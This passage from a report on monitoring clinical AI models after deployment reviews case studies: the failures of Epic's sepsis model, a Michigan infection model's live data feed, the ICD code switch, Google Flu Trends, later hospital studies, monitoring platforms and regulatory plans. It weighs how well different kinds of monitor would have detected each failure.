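| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent performance came from doctors already suspecting sepsis. A hospital that evaluated it on whole stays would have measured 0.87 and concluded it worked very well.

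The AUROC of 0.47 does not prove that the model was worse than guessing. Doctors often suspected sepsis within hours in patients who had it, which left few scores to take a maximum from, while a patient nobody suspected could accumulate scores for days. If scores were pure noise, the highest of 100 would beat the highest of 10 about 91 percent of the time, so even a model that guessed at random would have an AUROC below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues adjusted for the number of orders on record, but they kept all patients without sepsis in every comparison, so the adjustment would not remove this effect. The AUROC of a simple model they built from vital signs and similar data also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The result still gives no evidence that the Epic model identified patients before doctors did.

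A change detector would not have caught this failure, whether it tracked inputs, scores or accuracy. The model performed poorly in both its first and twelfth months at Michigan, so a monitor that used the first months as its baseline would have detected no change, and a chart with a baseline of 0.63 would have shown the model as stable.

A local test at installation would have caught the failure in about five weeks. Michigan had about 140 sepsis cases a month in Kamran and colleagues' data, so the hospital could have collected 100 cases by running the model silently for about three weeks, then waited two more for the outcomes. With 100 cases, a standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.06 around a measured AUROC of 0.63, and even the lowest value that Epic reported falls outside that range. Michigan was calculating scores by October 2018 at the latest, and its evaluation appeared in 2021.

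A test at one hospital does not show how well Epic's sepsis model works at others. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published results for the original version range from 0.47 to 0.83.

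*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's original sepsis model with the second version, released in 2022, at four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

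Even the better version needs local testing, because the four systems would have needed different alert thresholds (14, 29, 37 and 35) to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The share of positive results that were correct also depended on how they were counted. In the 2026 study, it was 13 to 26 percent when each patient's stay was counted once, and 2 to 4 percent when every score was counted separately and sepsis had to follow within four hours. A hospital therefore has to decide what an alert should achieve before it can judge whether the model has passed.

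### An infection model with a different live data feed

In another Michigan case, the hospital did test a model silently. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a model that predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They had built it on records from the hospital's research database. From July 2020 to June 2021 they ran it daily on live data, for 26,864 hospital stays, and hid the scores from staff.

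The live data differed from the research data even for the same patient on the same day. The live feed delivered records within eight hours, while the research database received them after between a day and a week, by which time other software had cleaned and reorganised them. If a nurse measured a patient's blood pressure at 8 a.m. but entered it at 2 p.m., recording the time as 8 a.m., the research database would show a reading at 8 a.m., but a live model running at noon would not have had it. The two systems also identified inpatients differently, one from a code for the type of visit and the other from the list of occupied beds.

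Ötles and colleagues separated the effect of the feed from the effect of time by running the same model on three sets of data:

1. Research data from 2019–2020.
2. Research data from 2020–2021, which they extracted afterwards.
3. Live data from 2020–2021.

Differences between the two sets of research data reflect changes in patients and care, but the live and research data from 2020–2021 cover the same period, so differences between them reflect the live data feed. The researchers concluded that the feed accounted for most of the loss in performance, even though the year included much of the pandemic.

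AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.778 in the earlier year to 0.767 on live data. With a margin of error of about 0.03 on each figure, no reasonable chart would have raised an alarm. The Brier score worsened more clearly, rising from 0.163 to 0.189. Working back from its confidence interval, a chart with one point every four weeks would have had limits of about ±0.014, so the first point would probably have crossed the upper limit. The label is a positive test during the stay, so nearly all the labels for that point would be available once its patients had gone home.

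That alarm would not have needed labels, though. For a patient who never catches the infection, the squared error is the square of the predicted risk. Only a small minority of inpatients catch it, so the Brier score is close to the average squared prediction. The two Brier scores imply that a typical patient's highest prediction rose from about 0.40 to about 0.43. A chart of the predicted risks could have shown this rise, as long as its baseline came from the research data.

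These figures also make the Brier score weak evidence of harm. Predicted risks of 0.40 are far too high for a rare infection, so the model was badly calibrated in both years. It could still help staff decide whom to isolate first, because that depends on how it ranks patients. Slightly higher scores for everyone would matter mainly if the hospital alerted staff at a fixed threshold.

The most direct monitor compares the two feeds for each patient. When yesterday's records reach the research database, the hospital can run the model on them again and subtract the live score. A large difference points to a problem in the feed, and comparing the inputs shows which field is responsible. This check needs no outcomes and would have produced results within about a week of the first live score. A detector that used the first live weeks as its baseline would have raised no alarm here or for Epic's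 model, because in both cases the fault was there from the start.

No patient was at risk in this case, because no clinician saw the scores. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends this kind of silent run whenever a hospital introduces a model in a new setting.

### When the diagnosis codes changed

A feed can also break later, when someone changes the records upstream. Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied this in *AI Gone Astray* (2022), using imitations of commercial sepsis models. They knew which kinds of input Epic's model used but not its formula, so they trained their own models on similar inputs from intensive care patients in Boston. The training data came from 2008 to 2010, and the hospital switched to new ICD diagnosis codes in October 2015. The table gives each model's AUROC.

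| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without them | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression with diagnosis codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without them | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The neural network with diagnosis codes ended up little better than chance. Without the codes, most of the loss disappeared, so the switch was probably the main cause. The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so its decline must have had another cause. Yang and colleagues found that doctors were taking fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay. Their definition of sepsis depends on when doctors take these samples, so the labels may have changed along with the patients.

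Counting diagnosis codes would have caught the switch almost immediately. The models used the codes for nine conditions, including diabetes and high blood pressure, and had not been trained on the new versions. If half of all patients normally have a code for high blood pressure, ten in a row would lack one by chance about one time in a thousand. Tracking accuracy would also have revealed the neural network's collapse, but only after enough patients had developed sepsis to measure it.

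This is an experiment, not a record of a commercial failure. Yang and colleagues say their results do not directly reflect the performance of Epic's product. Epic released it in 2018, so no hospital was running it when the codes changed. The large disruption to hospital records was real, however. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, in which one in six diagnostic categories became at least 20 percent more or less common at the switch.

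The performance of a model that predicted death in intensive care dropped suddenly when a hospital replaced its CareVue software with MetaVision. The new software recorded the same clinical measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored the model's performance by changing how they prepared its inputs. Comparing each field before and after the replacement would probably have revealed the problem on the first day, and the hospital knew the date in advance.

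### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated influenza levels in the United States from Google searches. It was meant to provide figures sooner than the official surveillance reports, which followed within weeks. Those reports also supplied the labels, so the true outcomes were available soon after each estimate, whether or not anyone was monitoring the model.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter season, and its estimates were too high from 2011 to 2013. Finlayson and colleagues, drawing on a 2014 analysis by Lazer and others, attribute its problems to relying too much on simple seasonal patterns and too little on other public data. In both periods, a given volume of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of influenza, so this was at least partly a concept shift.

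A monitor of outcomes would have given almost no advance warning of the 2009 failure, because it could raise an alarm only when the official figures arrived, and those figures already showed the epidemic. The alarm might have stopped people from trusting the model's next estimate, but it could not have replaced the early warning the model was supposed to give.

The later failure was much easier to catch. If a model's weekly errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance of eight high estimates in a row is 1 in 256. Official figures arrived two weeks late, so a chart that counted such runs could have raised an alarm about ten weeks after the errors began. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so a careful team might have waited for a longer run, but even with a six-month wait the alarm would have come well before the 2014 analysis. As with EuroSCORE, people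 kept using the model for years after the outcomes that revealed its error were available.

It is much less clear whether a label-free monitor would have helped. The mix of searches changes with the news, the season and Google's software, so a test on search terms would probably have raised frequent alarms, none of which could have shown whether the estimates were too high.

Zillow, an American property company, closed its home-buying business in 2021 after heavy losses. It could check its price forecast for a home against the true resale price only when it sold the home.

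### Verdicts by type of monitor

The verdicts in the last four columns are this report's own inferences. "Silent" means the monitor would probably have raised no alarms beyond its usual false ones.

| Failure | Who noticed | Kind of shift | Label delay | Inputs | Scores or alerts | Data-feed records | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic alerts, spring 2020 | Nurses, within 3 to 4 weeks | Patient mix, possibly concept shift | 3 to 14 days | Early, but staff knew of the pandemic | Share of patients: up to 2 weeks before the pause in pooled data, less at one hospital. Count: no useful lead | Silent | Uncertain; AUROC may have stayed flat |
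| Epic accuracy before the pandemic | Researchers, published 2021 | None over time | 3 to 14 days | Silent | Silent | Silent | Change detector silent; local test in about 5 weeks |
| Michigan infection model, 2020–2021 | Researchers, during a silent run | Live data differed from research data | Until discharge | Yes, if compared with research data | Yes, if compared with research data | Yes, within about a week | Brier score: yes, after the first month's patients went home. AUROC: silent |
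| Imitation sepsis models, code switch of 2015 | Researchers, in a replay | Changed input codes, later changed labels | Days | Yes, almost at once | Probably | Yes, almost at once | Yes for the neural network, but later |
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | Evident from official figures | Partly concept shift | Weeks | Unclear | Unclear | Silent | No useful lead |
| Google Flu Trends, 2011–2013 | Outside researchers, analysis published 2014 | Partly concept shift | Weeks | Unclear | Unclear | Silent | Yes, within months |

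## Monitoring of models in use in hospitals

Kopanitsa's July 2026 study comes closer to direct evidence on models in daily use than any replay does. It followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after each was introduced. During that time nobody retrained the models or changed their inputs or alert thresholds, so any loss of performance came from changes around them.

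System A scores ward patients' risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and system B scores emergency and ward patients for sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. Kopanitsa does not name the systems or their vendors.

### Four systems after installation

| System | AUROC, validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Calibration slope, validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
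|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, but the calibration slope fell by 0.13, well outside it. A team that tracked only AUROC would have seen almost no sign of the decline in calibration during that time.

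System D behaved differently. In the first six months, its AUROC fell by 0.03 and its calibration slope by 0.08. The two drops are about equally clear relative to their margins of error. By the end, it had lost more discrimination than any other system but had the best calibration slope. A team that tracked only calibration would have underestimated its decline.

Some of the decline may have been present from the first day. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value in the first three months, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. If the slope had fallen steadily from its validation value, the six-month figure would be twice the three-month one. The three figures fit an immediate drop of 0.05 followed by a loss of 0.02 a month, although a rapid decline that soon slowed would produce similar figures. An immediate drop would suggest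 that the live data differed from the validation data, as they did for Michigan's infection model.

It is also unclear which way the scores were wrong. System A's calibration intercept was −0.36 in the later period, but Kopanitsa does not specify whether this comes from a regression with the slope held at 1. If it does, the scores were too high overall, and patients with a score of 20 percent had a risk of about 15 percent. If the regression estimated the intercept and slope together, scores above about 22 percent were too high and lower scores were too low, so patients with a score of 5 percent had a risk of about 8 percent. Staff would get too many alerts in the first case and false reassurance about most patients in the second. Comparing the average score with the outcome rate, which stayed close to 9 percent, would show which case applies, but the paper does not report the average score.

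### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also tested which changes accompanied the loss of calibration. The next table gives the standardised regression coefficients. The coefficient of −0.42 for missing inputs means that when missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, the calibration slope fell by 0.42 standard deviations.

| System | Missing inputs | Late inputs | Changes in available fields | Patient demographics | Delay before outcomes |
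|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.05 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | −0.38 | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.04 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | −0.24 | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.06 | 7 to 30 days |

Operational signals tracked calibration much better than demographics did. The coefficients for demographics are all within the range of chance, as is the one for late inputs in system C. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mostly recent ones, such as the latest vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and unfinished nursing records. A hospital can act on missing inputs like these because they point to a particular laboratory or ward.

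The link with missing inputs was strongest for systems A and B, where an early signal saves the least time because outcomes arrive within two weeks. The coefficients for missing inputs were only about half as large for systems C and D, where outcomes can take a month or more. The best signal for system D was a change in which fields were available.

A control chart of missing inputs can respond quickly, but its limits should account for repeated predictions on the same patients. System A made about 2,000 predictions a day. If 5 percent of its laboratory inputs are normally missing, a daily p-chart has an upper limit of 6.5 percent, and a rise to 7 percent would usually trigger it within a day or two. But the system scored each patient about 12 times on average, and a result that is missing at noon is often still missing at one o'clock. If a day's predictions contain only as much information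 as single predictions for 170 patients, the limit should be about 10 percent, and the same rise would take more than two weeks to detect.

Kopanitsa tested no alarm rule of this kind, so the study gives no false-alarm rate, detection delay or lead time. Inputs can also go missing for harmless reasons, for example when doctors order fewer tests because their patients are healthier. To test whether the signals came before the decline, Kopanitsa related them to calibration one and two periods later and reports that the order held whichever system was left out. But the paper does not give the size of these delayed associations, and it describes the signals as preceding calibration loss or developing alongside it. A signal that changes in the same month as calibration is still useful because hospitals can see it before patient outcomes are known.

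### How far the four systems can be trusted as evidence

Two quantities that both change steadily over two years will be associated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's combined model of all four systems includes a term for time, which helps only if the trend is a straight line. A better test would compare predictions made from incomplete inputs with predictions made from complete inputs in the same month. If missing inputs caused the problem, the predictions made from complete inputs should have stayed calibrated.

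The margins of error are hard to reconcile with the amount of data. Two years of monthly figures provide 24 points. In a simple regression on that many points, a coefficient of −0.42 would have a confidence interval from about −0.82 to −0.02, but Kopanitsa reports −0.56 to −0.29. An interval that narrow would require the full model to explain nearly all the variation in calibration, or many more data points than one per month. The margin reported for System A's later AUROC, ±0.02, should be much smaller, because the system scored 105,000 patients.

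The study has one author and covers one organisation, and outsiders can't identify the systems, so they can't check the results against them. Kopanitsa excluded systems that were frequently retrained or given new thresholds, which could make decline look more common than it is in hospitals that maintain their models. Systems A and B, whose calibration fell most, also prompt urgent care, so some of their apparent decline could come from staff preventing patients from deteriorating. Kopanitsa analysed the records afterwards, so no alarm reached anyone who could have acted on it.

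### A second opinion on each brain scan

Stanford researchers have developed a monitor that checks individual predictions. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring Model*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on 2,919 scans with software that detects bleeding in the brain. Hospitals usually cannot inspect the inner workings of such software, so the monitor uses nothing from it but its answer. Five other neural networks examine the same scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the software. The radiologist can have more confidence in the answer if all five agree, but should look again or ask a colleague if few do.

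*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same monitor, also weighs the errors caught against the false alarms. It reports that warnings about positive results were worthwhile regardless of how common bleeds were. Warnings about negative results brought modest gains when bleeds were common, but when bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

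An invented example shows why. Suppose the software catches 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 percent of normal scans, and the monitor warns about 60 percent of the software's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 scans.

| Bleeds per 1,000 scans | Software's answer | Wrong answers | Warnings | Warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
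| 50 | Bleed | 95 | 62 | 93% |
| 50 | No bleed | 5 | 89 | 3% |
| 300 | Bleed | 70 | 69 | 61% |
| 300 | No bleed | 30 | 81 | 22% |

With 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans, a radiologist would recheck 89 negative scans to find three missed bleeds. Finding them may be worth the effort, but a radiologist who finds nothing in about 29 of every 30 rechecks may stop looking carefully. A hospital could use different limits for positive and negative results, or switch off warnings for negative results on a ward where bleeds are rare.

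The monitor is also laborious to extend to other products, because each new use requires labelled scans to train its own set of networks. Fang and colleagues found that performance improved little beyond about a quarter of their training data, and that four or five networks worked best. The monitor's accuracy differed by sex, age and race, and it tended to err on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds.

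Testing the measure of agreement between the software and the five networks on a fixed collection of scans shows whether it can identify doubtful answers, which is useful even if the data never change. Fang and colleagues suggest that it could also reveal a gradual loss of performance. A hospital could chart the weekly share of scans with low agreement, but that share would stay the same if a new scanner caused the same errors in the software and all five networks.

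### Chest X-rays at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a platform that monitors several things at once. They installed it at two NHS trusts in Britain and ran it with two commercial programs that interpret chest X-rays, using 898 stored X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. The platform processed the images inside each hospital and shared only summary figures. Results appeared on a dashboard after an average of 20 seconds.

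To find unusual images, the platform reduced each X-ray to 27 numbers and measured its distance from the average, allowing for how the numbers vary together. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site. Luis and colleagues report that 90 percent of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning, although the counts they list seem to cover only 66 of the 78, or 85 percent. Some of the images were counted as having problems because they showed implants or medical devices, which would still appear in a repeat X-ray.

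The number of flagged images is uninformative because it follows from how the team set the limit. They resampled the 898 images 1,000 times, recorded the distance that a tenth of the images exceeded in each sample, and chose a limit near the top of those values. This flags slightly under a tenth of the images, whatever their quality. The team also set the limit using the same images they tested, so the test could not show that the images had changed since an earlier period. The researchers report no similar check of unflagged images, so we don't know how much more common quality problems were among the flagged ones.

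The platform tracked the two programs' answers with CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, one chart was set to detect a doubling in the odds of a positive answer and another a halving. The team used simulations to set each chart's false-alarm probability at about 5 percent. Four charts raised an alarm, three for one program and one for the other.

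Those four alarms could all be false. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If the two programs reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and we would expect four false alarms. The study tested no corrective action, so it does not show whether any of the alarms would have led a hospital to find a fault.

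At the second site, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. The researchers therefore lost that site's results for images and program answers, and they recommend longer retention or automatic archiving. The deletion would also cause a problem in routine use of a model like Kopanitsa's system C, because many outcomes would arrive after the data needed to investigate a wrong prediction were gone.

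Luis and colleagues also checked whether staff became more willing to accept the programs' answers. At each site, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Their agreement with the programs stayed at about 72 percent at the first site and rose from about 70 to just over 80 percent at the second. The readers at the first site were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical work.

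Rising agreement could mean that readers had stopped checking carefully or that they had learned when the program was reliable. Only the true diagnoses could show which. No individual reader crossed the limits of a control chart. In Kopanitsa's study, how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts also had no clear relation to calibration in the two systems that recorded it. Staff behaviour may therefore be a weak substitute for outcomes, but staff can still give early warning by speaking up, as the nurses at Michigan did.

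### Who responds, and what it costs

Keyes and colleagues divide Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework into three parts. System integrity concerns whether the software is running, producing errors, or affected by changes to other hospital software. Performance concerns whether the model stays accurate as care changes, and impact concerns whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. A model can run properly and stay accurate without benefiting patients or clinicians, for example if its warnings arrive after doctors have already acted.

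Luis and colleagues mention two other programmes. The Mayo Clinic checks its radiology software daily, weekly and annually for use, failures, data drift and user complaints, with automatic alerts. Unilabs, a diagnostics company, monitors the reliability of its tools and how readers interact with them.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is building an automated platform called IMPACC. UCSF's *First Continuous AI-monitoring Platform in Clinical Care* describes it as a move from periodic manual checks of a few measures to continuous monitoring of many, with set criteria for when a person must step in. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a panel rated possible measures, and only those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward. The feasibility score matters because even an important outcome can't be monitored if nobody can extract it from the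 records. The university received a $5 million gift to develop the platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCSF Health receives $5M gift to develop AI monitoring platform*.

Few hospitals can expect a gift of that size. Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and a co-author of Keyes, asked about AI in general in Scientific American, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?"

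Staff time is a large part of the cost of monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nonprofit, describes hospitals that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It warns that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

The choice of alarm limits determines how much of that time goes to false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 20 models with four weekly charts each, and three people each spend two hours on every alarm. If nothing has changed at the hospital, limits at three standard deviations would produce about 11 false alarms a year, taking 67 hours of staff time. A 5 percent significance level would produce about 208, taking nearly 1,250 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. The wider limits take up much less staff time but are slower to detect a real shift.

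### How common monitoring is

Most guidance on governing AI in hospitals recommends monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 governance frameworks and found that 16 emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Only 9 percent of registered tools have a surveillance plan, which suggests that practice is well behind the guidance.

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports from interviews that most of the institutions and research groups used ad hoc monitoring methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year. Another participant described putting a tool into use and comparing its performance with the published figures "at some time point down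 the road".

An annual check might be enough for slow drift. It would have caught the decline in Kopanitsa's system A, whose slope was already at 0.88 in the first six months. But if a model breaks suddenly on a random day, the next annual check is six months away on average. The New York survival calculator became badly outdated much faster than that.

Hospitals may also start using a model before deciding when to stop using it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation Checklist* looked back at two AI deployments in the NHS. When the systems went live or began their pilots, preparations for data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but monitoring plans, rules for stopping, staff training and local testing were less complete. Two deployments cannot establish a national pattern, and nobody checked whether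 different reviewers would have scored them the same way.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

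Even if the count is right, it does not support Yesil's stronger claim that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". A study may leave out an arrangement that existed, and data staff can monitor a model without clinicians having a formal role. Twelve studies is also a small sample. If 20 percent of all deployments reported such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would contain none about 7 percent of the time.

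In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 sources from all fields, 100 of them academic and 36 from places such as company blogs and white papers. Methods for tracking performance and drift were the most developed, but the sources often overlooked practitioners' difficulties, and there were few automated tools that teams could adapt to their needs. Naveed and colleagues also describe an earlier review of monitoring in healthcare, which found little evidence or practical guidance on how to do it.

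### What regulators ask for

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act covers monitoring after a product reaches the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to apply it in medicine that divides the work between the company that supplies a system and the hospital that uses it. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

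The proposal has three parts, which differ in how ready the methods are:

| Area | Examples of what to monitor | What a hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Changed inputs and outputs, delays, software updates | System records, available at once |
| Technical | Calibration and error rates | True outcomes |
| Clinical | False positives, false negatives, late diagnoses, results by patient group | True outcomes, including those of patients the model did not flag |
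| Clinical | How often doctors override the system | Records of each decision |
| Organisational | Staff training, use outside the approved purpose | Audits of practice |

Hospitals can already track input changes, delays and software updates, but Kopanitsa's and Luis's studies do not establish the rate of useful alarms. False negatives are much harder to count because someone has to find out what happened to patients the model did not flag.

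Suppliers can see their product across many hospitals, while each hospital can see its own patients' outcomes and how its staff use the results. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to make monitoring possible as a condition of use. They say an independent body may also be needed, because suppliers are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. They suggest the American College of Radiology, which already accredits imaging centres and has begun developing an accreditation process for AI tools. Radiology would be a sensible place to start, since it accounted for about 76 percent of the AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of December 2025.

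The FDA is still looking for a method of evaluating AI devices after deployment, and has asked organisations how they do it. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the nonprofit ECRI, announced a contract with the agency to help develop a framework for measuring AI performance in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), he gave no timetable or contract value, and ECRI was still seeking hospitals to take part.

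ECRI has also started to accept reports about AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices, and has received some. Such a network could connect complaints that look minor in any one hospital. If ten hospitals each report one odd result after the same software update, someone who sees all ten reports has a reason to investigate. But the network depends on users noticing a problem, so it is likely to miss the slow loss of calibration that Kopanitsa describes.

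Schabacker also asked who in a hospital has the authority to intervene. As Health Data Management explains, a hospital needs to decide in advance who can override a device immediately, who can suspend it across a whole unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. If the data scientist who receives an alarm at night cannot switch off the model, patients may keep getting wrong scores until Monday, even if the problem was detected within an hour.
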